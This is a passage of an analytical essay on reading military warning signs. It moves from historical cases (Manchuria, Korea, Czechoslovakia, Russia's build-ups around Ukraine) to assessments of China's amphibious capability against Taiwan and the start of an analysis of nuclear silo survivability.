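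The Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria in August 1945 is a better test because the two countries were not yet at war. Japanese intelligence watched the Soviet build-up in the Far East for about six months. It estimated that the Trans-Siberian Railway would have to concentrate on military traffic for at least 100 days before an attack. By late July the trains were carrying almost nothing but supplies and support troops, so the Japanese inferred that the fighting units had already arrived. They concluded that an attack could come at any time after 1 August. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and attacked within hours. The Japanese got this right by tracking what the trains carried as well as how many there were, but this evidence only allowed them to estimate when the Soviet army would be ready, not when it would attack.

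### Korea in 1950 and Czechoslovakia in 1968

Soon after American troops entered the Korean War in the summer of 1950, reports arrived of Chinese soldiers travelling north by rail. The specialists who tracked Chinese units would not record a move until they could identify the unit, while warning analysts wanted to report a large movement at once, even without unit numbers. Some of the trains could also have been heading for Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, for an attack on the island. The specialists did not accept until around 1 October that parts of six Chinese armies were in Manchuria, next to Korea. Grabo, a warning analyst, reckoned that their rules had delayed the warning by at least six weeks. She was siding with her own colleagues, but the specialists' figures were clearly too low, and she thought the true Chinese deployment was probably at least double most estimates.

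On 3 October 1950, Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the war if American and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South Korea. China had a mobilised army to back this threat, and the Americans were about to cross. Yet when President Truman met Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, on 15 October, both thought China was unlikely to intervene. Chinese troops appeared in Korea about eleven days later. In mid-November, an interagency committee gave a warning that Grabo considered substantial but not emphatic. MacArthur kept advancing towards the Chinese border until the main Chinese offensive hit his forces on 26 November.

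In 1968, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its communist leader, Alexander Dubček, from loosening the party's control over politics and the press. Some of the units that invaded on the night of 20 August had deployed to the border on 7 and 8 May. In the summer, the Soviet army took trucks and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest, and by early August it had 11 or 12 divisions in Poland, where it normally kept two. It described much of the supply effort as an exercise. Grabo thought the supplies were perhaps the most decisive evidence of all, because she believed only an invasion required so many trucks, while the divisions on the border might have been there just to frighten Prague.

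A pause after troops arrive may mean only that their supplies are still on the way. American intelligence judged that the Soviet forces were highly ready by about 1 August. Concern faded when nothing happened in the next few days, although supplies were still moving and the supposed supply exercise did not finish until 10 August.

It is harder to say what the May deployment revealed about Soviet intentions. The Soviet leadership spent the summer pressing Dubček to reverse his reforms, and made its final decision to invade only on 17 August. An analyst who announced in May that Moscow had decided to invade would have been wrong, although the invasion in August would have made the claim look prescient. The same divisions served first as a threat and then as the invasion force. On this timetable, even the trucks showed that Moscow was preparing to invade if pressure failed, rather than that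 it had given up on pressure.

Another weakness of Grabo's main cases is that most of them ended in an attack. By contrast, after Russia mobilised in the spring of 2021, most of the troops went home.

### Russia's two build-ups around Ukraine

Russia had seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and had supported separatists in the eastern region of Donbas since. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Military Mobilization on Ukraine's Borders and in Occupied Crimea* records that in March 2021 Russia began exercises in Crimea and near the Ukrainian border, and accused Ukraine of preparing an offensive. The European Union's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, called the buildup the largest Russian deployment ever on Ukraine's borders, according to DW's *Russia has moved more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine*.

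Most analysts did not expect an invasion. On 1 April, Clark (2021) judged in *Russia in Review* that Russia probably wanted to pressure Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2021) reported that US intelligence considered a large ground invasion unlikely because Russia had not put the necessary supplies in place. On 22 April, Russia ordered its troops back to their bases.

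The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Troop Movements and Tensions Along the Ukrainian Border* (2021) reported that the troops were moving towards Ukraine again by mid-October. Some belonged to the 41st Combined Arms Army, which is usually based in Siberia. CSIS's *Moscow’s Continuing Ukrainian Buildup* used satellite images to locate it more than 3,000 kilometres from that base. In January, US officials revealed that Russia had sent blood to its forces near the border, according to Voice of America's *Officials Say Russia Moved Blood Supplies Near Ukraine, Adding to US Concern*. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

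| | Spring 2021 | Winter 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| **Troops** | DW: "more than 100,000", which the EU had first put at 150,000 | Congressional Research Service: more than 100,000, and by 5 February 83 battalion tactical groups, with 14 more on the way |
| **Logistics** | Foreign Policy Research Institute: too few spare parts and too little ammunition for a large invasion | CSIS: 17 per cent more buildings for storage and troops near the Russian town of Yelnya |
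| **Medical supplies** | Field hospitals, though US intelligence thought there were too few for an invasion | Field hospitals and blood |
| **Duration** | March to late April, though some equipment stayed | At least four months, ending in the invasion |
| **Political demands** | No published list | NATO must rule out Ukrainian membership and pull back from eastern Europe |

Troop numbers barely distinguish the two cases until February. Each force had about 100,000 troops, and one of them went home. The number of battalion tactical groups, which combine infantry, armour and artillery, was more informative because US officials could compare it with the number needed for an invasion. On 5 February they estimated that 70 per cent of the groups needed were in place.

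Medical support was a less clear sign that Russia would invade Ukraine than people often suggest. CSIS's *Unpacking the Russian Troop Buildup along Ukraine’s Border* found a field hospital at a training ground near Voronezh in satellite images from 10 April 2021. Copple treats the field hospitals that Russia set up near the border on 19 February 2022 as a warning that the attack was only days away, but they could not have been proof, because similar hospitals had appeared ten months earlier.

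Russia's reported blood supplies near Ukraine were probably better evidence of war preparation, because refrigerated red cells keep for only about six weeks and an army on exercise needs very little blood. But outsiders learned about the supplies from anonymous American officials, and Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops* reported that Ukraine's own defence ministry doubted the story.

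Russia's demands are the hardest sign to interpret. Published demands fit a bluff fairly well, because a government that wants concessions has to say what it wants. But a government that has decided to attack may also publish demands it expects the other side to refuse, so that it can blame the refusal for the war. In late January the United States rejected the demand to keep Ukraine out of NATO, as Deseret News noted. If Russia was bluffing, it then had growing reason to settle for less or send its troops home, but it did neither.

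### What Washington and London saw

In November 2021 President Joe Biden sent William Burns, the CIA director, to warn Moscow against invading Ukraine. Burns spoke to Vladimir Putin by telephone, came back alarmed and told Biden that he thought Putin would attack. According to the Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders, much of the key American and British evidence came from satellite images and intercepted communications. The two governments had no single captured plan, and one person who had seen the evidence detected no human source.

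Some of the intercepted military messages concerned actions that would have made little sense without an invasion, though none mentioned one. Russia had started a programme to enlarge its reserves, and pro-Russian groups inside Ukraine were doing work that could support a military operation. Some of the information pointed to action west of the Dnipro river, far beyond Donbas. In January the Americans learned that Russian airborne troops would land at Hostomel airport near Kyiv, and that Russian officials were listing Ukrainians to intern or kill and others to put in power.

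Those lists were stronger evidence of war preparation than another tank regiment would have been. A government that only wants to frighten its neighbour needs the neighbour to see its soldiers, but it gains nothing from secretly deciding who will run the occupied country. Russia could have leaked false lists, but that becomes less likely when the lists match reserve call-ups, supplies and dozens of other details from separate sources.

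According to The Intercept (2022), Pentagon analysts warned that the deployment was much larger and more expensive than a bluff would require. Grabo had argued more generally that there are cheaper ways to bluff. This argument is good when a bluff could gain little, but it weakens as the possible gain grows. If Putin thought a threat might win him control over Ukraine's foreign policy, he might have paid for a very expensive bluff.

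For months the Americans had evidence that Russia was planning an attack but not that Putin had decided to launch it. In December and January the CIA still reported that he had not committed himself, although his army was preparing for an attack. On 11 February Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, described an attack as an option, saying that Russia had all the forces it needed and "could choose, in very short order" to begin a major one, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported. The next day Biden spoke to Putin, found him uninterested in negotiating and told aides that war was inevitable. On 18 February he said publicly that Russia would invade within a week.

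Accounts conflict over when Putin decided to attack Ukraine. The officials who spoke to The Intercept said he decided just before the attack. Some CIA analysts later settled on the first half of 2020 as the most likely time, according to Taipei Times. Both may be partly right, if Putin resolved in 2020 to control Ukraine by force if necessary and committed to a particular attack only in February 2022. But the earlier date depends heavily on hindsight, because it is based on events such as the constitutional changes that let Putin stay in power, which he would have wanted whether or not he planned a war.

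### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv expected a bluff

The French and German intelligence services could also see the Russian troops. Étienne de Poncins, then the French ambassador in Kyiv, recalled that "we differed in our analysis of what was in Putin's head". A British defence intelligence official told Taipei Times that the continental Europeans had started by asking why Putin would invade, while the British had started by asking why he wouldn't.

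The Europeans had serious reasons to doubt that Russia's force could conquer Ukraine. A Western service obtained Russian estimates that only 10 per cent of Ukrainians would resist, but even that would have been about 4 million people, far too many for the force on the border. Poland's foreign intelligence service added that the troops in Belarus, who would have to take Kyiv from the north, were mostly new conscripts short of fuel and ammunition. They looked like a distraction from a smaller attack in Donbas. Thierry Burkhard, the chief of France's defence staff, later said that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought that Russia had other options.

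Some observers correctly expected that invading Ukraine would bring Russia heavy losses, but wrongly concluded that Putin would not invade. Leaders decide according to what they believe their forces can achieve, and Putin overestimated his. The Americans and British relied too much on Russia's own estimates of its strength and expected Kyiv to fall within a couple of weeks. Those inflated estimates were a poor basis for predicting how the war would go, but they were the right evidence for predicting whether Putin would start it.

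European officials also remembered the false intelligence that the United States and Britain had presented before invading Iraq in 2003. To protect their sources, the Americans often hid where their most sensitive information came from. One European foreign minister said that the Americans had in effect asked allies to take their word, which was hard for someone who had believed them in 2003.

The build-up in spring 2021 probably also made sceptics more confident that Russia would not attack. They had watched it assemble about 100,000 troops, then withdraw most of them after Biden offered a summit. Anyone who thought Russia now mobilised to get attention had less reason to see a second mobilisation as a sign of an attack. Some dates on which the Americans had thought an attack possible, including 16 February 2022, had also passed without one.

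Zelensky played down the danger for a different reason. He feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, and he suspected that Putin wanted to bring down Ukraine this way without invading. Ukraine's security service had noticed Russian spies trying to recruit even chauffeurs and minor officials. In February, Ukrainian border guards intercepted a message from a Chechen commander in Belarus saying that his men would soon be in Kyiv. Zelensky heard the recording but was still not convinced that Russia would invade.

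Zelensky's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, spoke often to Dmitry Kozak, Putin's main official for Ukraine. If Kozak told Yermak that an invasion was absurd, he probably believed it, because Putin had not told him about the plan. An honest, well-placed source can therefore mislead when only a few people know the plan.

By the end, the French and German services accepted that Russia might take some military action, but they still ruled out an assault on Kyiv. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, flew to Kyiv for meetings on the evening of 23 February. Polish intelligence officers had to help get him out the next day.

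### Threats, and attacks that leaders call off

Sceptics who doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine were wrong, but their reasoning was reasonable. A mobilised army can win concessions without fighting, but only if it looks able to attack. A government that wants its threat to work will therefore make many of the preparations that a real attack would need, perhaps including field hospitals. But a long delay does not show that a state is bluffing, since the Soviet divisions around Czechoslovakia waited for more than three months before invading in 1968.

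Leaders also sometimes prepare an attack in earnest and then find they do not need it. Grabo's example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States assembled forces to attack Soviet missile bases in Cuba. The Soviet Union removed the missiles, so no attack followed, but she argued that this did not make the preparations a bluff. Her reading is plausible, though nobody can check it. President Kennedy also secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, and historians still argue about what he would have done if the Soviet leaders had refused.

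The purpose of Russia's build-up in spring 2021 is also unclear. American intelligence had suggested that Putin might use a speech on 21 April to make the case for military action. Biden called him a week before the speech and proposed a summit. The speech was mild, and Russia ordered a withdrawal the next day. Putin may have wanted a meeting all along, or he may have seriously considered a smaller operation and then dropped it. He may also have been preparing for the later invasion, since Russia left some troops and equipment near the border, which made the next mobilisation quicker.

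The call may even have prevented an attack that spring. If it did, the people who raised the alarm were right, but anyone who judges warnings by whether an attack followed would count theirs as a false alarm and trust the next one less.

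## Amphibious forces: reading China's ability to land on Taiwan

China is visibly building up its forces through assault ships, landing barges, altered ferries and regular landing exercises, but nobody has reported a mobilisation opposite Taiwan like the one Russia carried out around Ukraine. Arguments about this build-up tend to confuse whether China could take the island with whether its leaders have decided to try.

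### What a landing needs

The Taiwan Strait is 130 to 220 kilometres wide, according to CIMSEC, an American centre for maritime security. An invader has to cross it and land troops on a defended beach, with armoured vehicles that can swim ashore or drive off a landing craft. Heavier forces must then arrive faster than the defenders can gather against the beachhead. Fuel and ammunition have to come over the beach until the invaders capture a working port. According to PLA sources cited by the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, the operation would require 3,000 military trains, a million vehicles, more than 2,100 aircraft and 30 million tons of supplies.

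China has many troops trained for the first wave of a landing. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), lists six army amphibious brigades, plus four marine brigades that would join an invasion. But the Pentagon judged that China "almost certainly" lacked the conventional sea and air transport for a large assault, and it saw no sign that the navy was adding many tank landing ships or medium landing craft.

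Amphibious lift is the troops, vehicles and supplies that the available ships can land on a hostile shore at one time. In 2022 Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, estimated China's lift in *Mind the Gap, Part 2*, published by War on the Rocks. He used tracking signals to count the large Chinese car ferries and vehicle carriers in active use, estimated their deck space, and compared it with the space a PLA heavy brigade would need. Such a brigade has more than 5,000 troops and, by his figures, needs at most about 46,000 square metres.

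| Ships | Equipment carried, in heavy brigades | How it gets ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Navy assault ships | About 1, with 21,000 troops | Directly onto a beach |
| Ferries with military ties | More than 2 | Amphibious vehicles swim from the ship, and the rest need a causeway or port |
| Vehicle carriers with military ties | At least 5 | Over a temporary pier or through a captured port |
| **All of them** | **More than 8, with about 60,000 troops** | |

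One of the ferries cost about $70 million and has about 6,000 square metres of vehicle deck, so seven or eight like it could carry a brigade. An American San Antonio-class landing ship costs about $1.5 billion and is slightly larger, but has only 2,300 square metres of vehicle deck. It can also keep 800 marines at sea for months, but that is of little use on a crossing that takes less than a day. Shugart estimated that if the civilian ships shuttled continuously, they alone could probably deliver more than 300,000 troops and their vehicles in about ten days.

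### Three brigades or eight

Shugart's totals assume that nobody sinks the ships. Five of the eight brigades also travel on vehicle carriers, which cannot unload until the invaders have a pier or a port. McVann (2026), in *The Three Nevers*, therefore counted only the navy's ships and the modified ferries, and arrived at about three brigades for the first wave. Taiwan's army has seven active combined-arms brigades and 20 reserve infantry brigades. By the common rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, three brigades should be able to beat one. Taiwan could not bring its whole army to the landing site, but few of its beaches suit a landing, so its commanders know roughly where to expect one.

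The crossing is also dangerous. Taiwan's coastal missiles reach about 120 to 150 kilometres, which covers most of the strait. McVann argues that Taiwan would only have to disrupt the invasion timetable enough to leave the first troops ashore without support, and would not have to destroy the fleet.

A rough calculation shows how resistance could reduce the number of troops landed. Suppose the fleet can carry 30,000 troops a day, with each ship crossing once a day. Without losses, it would land 300,000 troops in ten days. If the defenders sank 10 per cent of the remaining ships on each inbound trip, about 176,000 troops would get ashore and 35 per cent of the ships would be left. If they sank 20 per cent each time, about 107,000 troops would get ashore and 11 per cent of the ships would be left. The fleet's initial capacity is the same in all three cases, and nobody knows what the real loss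 rate would be.

Shugart (2021) responds in *Mind the Gap* to the objection that ferries are easy to sink. He argues that warships would escort them and notes that attacks on shipping during the Iran-Iraq war destroyed only about a quarter of the more than 400 merchant ships they hit. This answers the objection reasonably well but is less convincing about delay, since a burning ferry may stay afloat and still miss its scheduled landing.

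McVann also argues from precedent, saying that no force has ever landed against a credible threat from coastal cruise missiles, dropped a large airborne force into modern air defences, or flown a large opposed helicopter assault over such a distance. But he concedes that big landings have been rare since the Second World War. This part of his case is fairly weak, because hardly anyone has tried these things and failed.

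*How China Can Take a Port in Taiwan*, published by Sayers and Spencer-Churchill on 30 November 2026, simulated the first 24 hours of a landing. In the simulation, China put six brigades ashore using paratroopers, helicopters, marine craft, civilian landing craft and a vehicle ship in a harbour. Their earlier work had found that the navy's ships could not land enough marines to win at the most suitable ports, which are near cities such as Taipei and Kaohsiung. The new paper concluded that the thinly defended coast between Taizhong and Kaohsiung was very vulnerable. But it assumed that China had already won control of the air and silenced Taiwan's anti-ship missiles, and it left the fighting at sea and in the air for a later study. Overcoming Taiwan's air and sea defences is much of what makes a landing hard, so the result is closer to a measure of gross capability than of net capability.

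### Blair against Shugart

In 2026 Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, argued in Foreign Affairs that China cannot conquer Taiwan. According to a summary by Semafor, he rated China's maritime capabilities on par with those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom. He also accused the army generals who dominate the PLA of "breathtaking ignorance" of maritime warfare. In 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that Taiwanese and American capability would be higher relative to the PLA's in 2027 (Taipei Times, 2025).

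In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026) replied that Blair treated the shortage of naval landing ships as decisive and overlooked civilian ships. He added that China's navy has more than twice as many combat ships as the French, Japanese and British navies combined. Over roughly a decade, China has built more than 400 hardened aircraft shelters, while the US Air Force has built 22 in the region. Blair expected drones to favour Taiwan, but Taiwan's president has proposed building about 200,000 over five years, a number Ukraine would produce in about ten days at its planned 2026 rate.

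Shugart thinks that China has, or soon will have, a plausible path to success, though success would be far from assured. He disputes the claim that China cannot succeed, and public evidence can hardly support that claim. He also has the stronger argument about lift. McVann's objection is harder for him to answer, because McVann accepts his figures but questions how three brigades would hold a beach.

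Xi's opinion of the PLA matters more for predicting an attack than Blair's or Shugart's, just as Putin's inflated view of his army mattered more than its real strength. The Pentagon thinks China's leaders see their forces improving but "remain unsure" that they could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States.

### Assault ships, ferries and landing barges

Equipment is better evidence of a planned invasion if it has few other uses. The table is ordered roughly from the least specialized equipment to the most.

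| Equipment | Other uses | Recent developments |
|---|---|---|
| Car ferries and vehicle carriers | Everyday commercial traffic | China builds many to military standards and groups their owners into PLA transport units |
| Large assault ships | Disaster relief, evacuations, operations far from home | The newest, the *Sichuan*, should join the fleet in 2027 |
| Civilian landing craft | Coastal cargo | They landed military vehicles straight onto a beach in summer 2025 |
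| Tank landing ships and medium landing craft | Supplying garrisons and small islands | No significant expansion |
| Ferries with altered stern ramps | Hardly any | The PLA used them to launch amphibious vehicles in a 2020 exercise |
| Shuiqiao landing barges | Unloading where there is no usable port | Three of them link into an 820-metre pier |

The large assault ships, which attract the most attention, are poor evidence of a plan to invade Taiwan. In 2021 Shugart noted that the Pentagon thought the navy was building its amphibious fleet more for missions around the world than for a beach assault. The ferries altered to launch amphibious armoured vehicles from the stern are much better evidence, because a shipping company has no commercial reason to do this.

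Shugart and J. Michael Dahm described the barges in *CMSI Notes*, a series from the China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College. The first set of three formed its pier on a beach in southern China in March 2025, while a shipyard was still building the second set. The barges broadcast no tracking signals and carry a military paint scheme, so they very likely belong to the navy. Dahm and Shugart cautioned that the pier might unload vehicles faster than they could leave a cramped and possibly contested beach.

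The barges resemble the hypothetical ones in the earlier worked example, which raised the estimated chance of a planned attack from 5 to 24 per cent but left hedging a much likelier explanation. The number of barges may be more informative than the fact that they exist. Two sets make two piers, each an obvious target. A government that expected to supply an army this way would probably want spares, while one developing an option could build a couple and practise. An observer would learn more from a sudden order for ten more sets than from another assault ship.

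In an earlier study for the China Maritime Studies Institute, based on ship movements in 2023, Dahm judged that the PLA's civilian fleet probably could not support a major invasion until at least 2030. But after the barges appeared, he and Shugart wrote that the PLA might have "significantly advanced its timetable".

The lack of new tank landing ships is good evidence against a planned invasion only if the PLA needs them. In *Civilian Shipping and Maritime Militia*, Henley (2022), a retired intelligence analyst, argued that the PLA intends to requisition civilian ships and their militia crews instead, and that this could be good enough for a large assault. He regards these ships as central to the PLA's preferred method rather than a stopgap. If he is right, observers who count only naval landing ships are underestimating China's ability to land on Taiwan, much as the Americans underestimated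 Japan's ability to use torpedoes in the shallow water of Pearl Harbor.

Civilian ships also make hedging very cheap. In the earlier example, a landing fleet that cost 10 units and would be worth 200 in an emergency was worth buying if the chance of needing it was above 5 per cent. Ferries pay for themselves by carrying passengers, so the only added cost is making them fit for an invasion. If that costs 1 unit, the threshold falls to half a per cent, and the spending makes sense even for leaders who are almost sure they will never invade.

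### The landing drills of 2025 and 2026

*Everything Everywhere All At Once* (Wang, Bernardo and colleagues, 2026) uses commercial satellite images to reconstruct a large PLA exercise of August 2025. Troops landed in three places at once, which had not been observed before. The exercise areas stretched over about 360 kilometres of coast, roughly the distance between Taipei and Kaohsiung. They included fish farms and anti-landing obstacles like those an invader would probably meet on Taiwan's shore.

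Disaster relief cannot explain an exercise like that. The exercise is good evidence that the PLA is rehearsing an invasion of Taiwan in particular, which places China on the "option" rung of the ladder. It is much weaker evidence of a decision to invade, because the PLA had already held four major exercises of this kind without doing so.

A newer drill in Dacheng Bay, about 280 kilometres from Taiwan's main island, had begun by 1 November 2026 and was still going on 27 November. The Straits Times' *Chinese military tests new Taiwan landing tactics in coastal drills* (2026) described the drill based on satellite images and an analysis by ingeniSPACE, a geospatial data company. Eight civilian vessels, four of them barges, repeatedly formed and took apart a floating bridge about 800 metres long. Four landing craft took part, and navy ships were nearby. The analysts saw no purpose-built bridging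 equipment.

Jason Wang of ingeniSPACE thought the PLA was practising ways to supply an invasion without attracting much notice. Improvised bridges would give it more places to unload along Taiwan's coast. A senior security official, whose name and country the newspaper did not give, called the drill routine, though later in the year than usual. The official thought it was practice for seizing small islands quickly, and said the barges would be "live targets" in a war. China's defence ministry did not comment on the drill, but had said the day before that its recent training was "entirely legitimate and reasonable".

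This drill should raise an observer's estimate of the chance of a planned invasion very little. The PLA had held landing drills in the same bay in 2023 and 2024, and a state that only wanted the option to invade would have the same reasons to experiment. The drill did increase China's gross capability, if the bridge works in rougher conditions and under fire. Its late date departs from routine, which usually deserves attention, but does not fit an imminent crossing. *Chinese Reluctance to Invade Taiwan and its Policy Implications* (Thompson, 2025) gives April and October as the months with the best weather.

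Wang and colleagues warned that using civilian ships makes an attack harder to see coming. A ferry can leave its normal route and load troops at short notice. One exercise in 2022 involved half the vessels of China's largest ferry operator, so it is normal for ferries to be missing from their routes during the exercise season. It would be more alarming if ferries disappeared from their northern and southern routes at the same time and stayed away after the exercises ended.

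### Where the 2027 date came from

The PLA turns 100 in 2027. China's top military body set a modernisation goal for that year in late 2019, according to the Pentagon, and the party announced it in October 2020. The public version calls for faster modernisation and does not mention invading Taiwan.

The 2027 date became famous in March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate that he saw a threat to Taiwan "in the next six years". Journalists have reported his remark differently. Yang's CNN article, *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*, reports that Davidson said China wanted to be ready to invade by then, and that others took him to mean that Beijing could act in 2027.

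In February 2023, CIA Director William Burns said the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready by 2027, according to Radio Free Asia's *CIA director* (2023). He added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade "in 2027, or any other year". The Washington Times (2026) later wrote that Burns had called an attack a matter of when, not if, which does not match his 2023 statement.

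| Date | Source | Claim | Rung of the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Davidson | A threat within six years | Unclear |
| February 2023 | Burns | An order to be ready by 2027, with no decision to invade | Ability and option |
| December 2025 | Pentagon | A goal of being able to win by the end of 2027, and work on several military options | Ability, option and contingency plan |
| March 2026 | ODNI | Plans under development, but no current intention to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline | Contingency plan, conditional intention and no decision |

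The last three judgements do not conflict. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, was careful to write that the 2026 assessment contradicts "a widespread interpretation" of Burns's statement, since it does not contradict the statement itself. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) was less careful, describing the assessment as appearing to walk back a Pentagon projection that Beijing "wanted" to take the island by force as early as 2027. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, more accurately described 2027 as a deadline for developing capabilities.

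The Pentagon contributed to the confusion. Its summary states that the PLA "must be able" to win a decisive victory over Taiwan by 2027, then restates this as China "expects to be able" to win a war by the end of that year. A government can order its forces to be ready without expecting them to be, and the same document describes China's leaders as unsure.

Other officials did predict a war. In January 2023 General Mike Minihan of the US Air Force wrote in a leaked memo, "My gut tells me we will fight in 2025." That year passed without a war, which refuted his forecast. By contrast, nobody outside China can check whether its military has met an order to be ready.

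An earlier deadline is a better test of what such orders mean. In 2021 Henley told a congressional commission that China had probably aimed to be able to invade by 2020 and had probably met that goal. James Fanell, the retired intelligence chief who attacked the ODNI assessment, also gives 2020 as the PLA's deadline for this ability. If they are right, one readiness deadline has already passed without an invasion, which suggests that the new one is also a target for building forces. But this is only one case, and the PLA may have needed a second deadline because it missed the first.

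### What critics and Beijing say about intent

Fanell drew the opposite conclusion, telling The Washington Times that, given everything the PLA has acquired and rehearsed since 2020, China is "increasingly likely" to use force. He is inferring intent from a build-up, and by the earlier calculation that is weak evidence. He could be right, but he would need evidence that China would have acquired noticeably less if it were only keeping its options open.

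Kowalewski (2026), in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, made the stronger criticism that Beijing prefers to take Taiwan peacefully but may be running out of peaceful ways to do so. The share of Taiwan's outward investment that goes to China fell from 44 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2023, and fewer people in Taiwan call themselves Chinese. If Xi concludes that pressure has failed, he may regard force as necessary even though he dislikes it. This argument about conditional intention is hard to dismiss because Chinese law allows the use of force if the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted.

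She also objected that the unclassified assessment deals only with invasion, although China could blockade the island or attack it with missiles. Either would require much less than a landing. But the new capabilities she cites, including the *Sichuan*, show, in her words, an intention to keep the option of force open, which is hedging.

Outsiders on both sides also have to take the 2026 assessment largely on trust because, as The Star pointed out, ODNI published its conclusion without its reasoning. John Tkacik, a former State Department analyst, told The Washington Times that he suspected the broad conclusion was right but found the reasoning simplistic. He thought the PLA's daily flights and patrols around Taiwan, which the unclassified text leaves out, should have tempered the assessment.

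Analysts who doubt that China will invade Taiwan usually point to how difficult and damaging an invasion would be for China. The Stimson Center (2025) argues that conquering Taiwan would be the largest and most complex military operation in history, and that it could bring sanctions and damage Xi's standing at home. ODNI expects Beijing to weigh the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention. These are good reasons to consider an invasion unlikely, but they do not justify ignoring signs of mobilisation. French officials had equally good reasons in early 2022 to doubt that Russia would invade Ukraine, and it did.

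Observers also draw opposite conclusions from Xi's removal of senior officers. Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, told CNN that by purging the military's highest levels, the leadership had effectively set an invasion aside for at least two years. Researchers at the China Maritime Studies Institute found no sign that the upheaval had hurt readiness or the development of new forces. Both could be right, because new commanders can keep shipyards and exercises running even if a leader would not choose them to run the most complicated landing ever attempted. The purges are therefore evidence against an attack soon, but they are little help in judging the likelihood of one in 2030.

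Beijing gives several explanations for its forces. Under its official defence policy, the PLA is to "oppose and contain" Taiwanese independence, which is deterrence. Chinese media have linked the 2027 goals to countering American forces in the region and pushing Taiwan's leaders to negotiate on Beijing's terms. In March 2026 Zhu Fenglian, spokeswoman for the Taiwan Affairs Office, said that China would "retain the option to take all necessary actions", which is close to a definition of hedging. When asked about the American assessment, the foreign ministry told US institutions to stop hyping a "China threat". Beijing does not admit to planning an attack, but it would not admit to that in any case.

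### Telling the four explanations apart

China's pressure on Taiwan adds a fourth explanation, coercion, to planned use, deterrence and hedging. Coercion means using threats or limited force to make Taiwan do something, such as accept talks on unification, whereas deterrence aims to stop it from doing something. The forces look much the same in each case, so timing, visibility and leaders' demands are more useful for telling the explanations apart.

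| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned use | Hurried purchases on the scale of a whole campaign, then hidden preparations to supply an army and govern the island | Ferries on their normal routes and reservists at home as each good season approaches |
| Deterrence of independence | Public shows of force that follow moves by Taipei and then subside | Growing pressure when Taipei has done nothing new |
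| Coercion | Constant visible pressure, blockade practice and terms for ending it | Costly preparations that China tries to hide, or no terms on offer |
| Hedging | Steady buying, cheap conversions and experiments, with no rush | Large, sudden orders for equipment with no other use |

Two big exercises in 2024 fit deterrence well. The PLA rehearsed a blockade in May after the inauguration of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, and again in October after his National Day speech. But Chinese forces also carried out 38 joint patrols around the island that year, about one every ten days. Coast guard ships entered restricted waters near Taiwan's Kinmen and Matsu islands about 13 times a week, up from eight in 2023. The Pentagon concluded from this pattern, and from Beijing's frequent omission of the phrase "peaceful unification", that China wants to compel unification, not merely deter independence.

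The patrols are better evidence for that than the missing phrase, since a Chinese office later repeated that peaceful unification remains basic policy. The Pentagon saw few positive inducements in 2024, which fits coercion less well, because pressure works best when the target sees something to gain by giving in. Coercion has spread to new waters. In a 2026 paper for the China Maritime Studies Institute, Ryan Martinson reported that Chinese coast guard ships had been continuously present east of Taiwan since early June. Beijing called this a response to an agreement between Japan and the Philippines to settle their sea boundary. Martinson warned that it could also let China move faster to a quarantine, in which its coast guard would control shipping to the island.

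The landing drills fit hedging or planned use better than deterrence or coercion. China could frighten Taipei without practising among fish farms or testing an improvised bridge. A threat also has to be visible to work, yet Wang's company found signs of jamming in a blurred radar image of Dacheng Bay. This evidence is only moderate, because China may assume that commercial satellites will publicise its drills anyway.

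Of those two, the evidence so far favours hedging. As of the latest public studies, China had built a small number of landing barges, relied on commercial ships and kept replacing its senior commanders. China is most likely coercing Taiwan now while building a serious option to invade later. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, observed that the pressure campaign has not displaced preparations for a blockade or an invasion. This explanation would be much less plausible if China began ordering barges in bulk, stockpiling for a long war or secretly choosing officials to run Taiwan.

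The next month with good weather for a landing is April 2027. For a landing then, trains, ammunition and ferries would have to start moving well beforehand, and a movement anywhere near the size PLA planners describe would be very hard to hide. A blockade or missile attack would give much less notice, because China could begin either one with ships and missile units already in place. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) warned that China was getting better at attacking Taiwan with little notice.

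## Nuclear arsenals: what warheads and silos reveal about their purpose

While the PLA has been rehearsing landings, China has been building about 350 new silos for long-range nuclear missiles. A state could use such missiles to start a nuclear war or to retaliate, but analysts can use simple arithmetic to work out how well a given force would serve each purpose.

A first strike is an opening nuclear attack, usually meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever weapons survive. Counterforce means attacking the enemy's weapons instead of its cities. A state has a second-strike force if enough of its weapons could survive a counterforce attack for it to retaliate.

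### How many silos survive

Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. A silo survives only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The attack therefore destroys 96 per cent of the silos.

| | 20 silos | 300 silos |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads the attacker uses | 40 | 600 |
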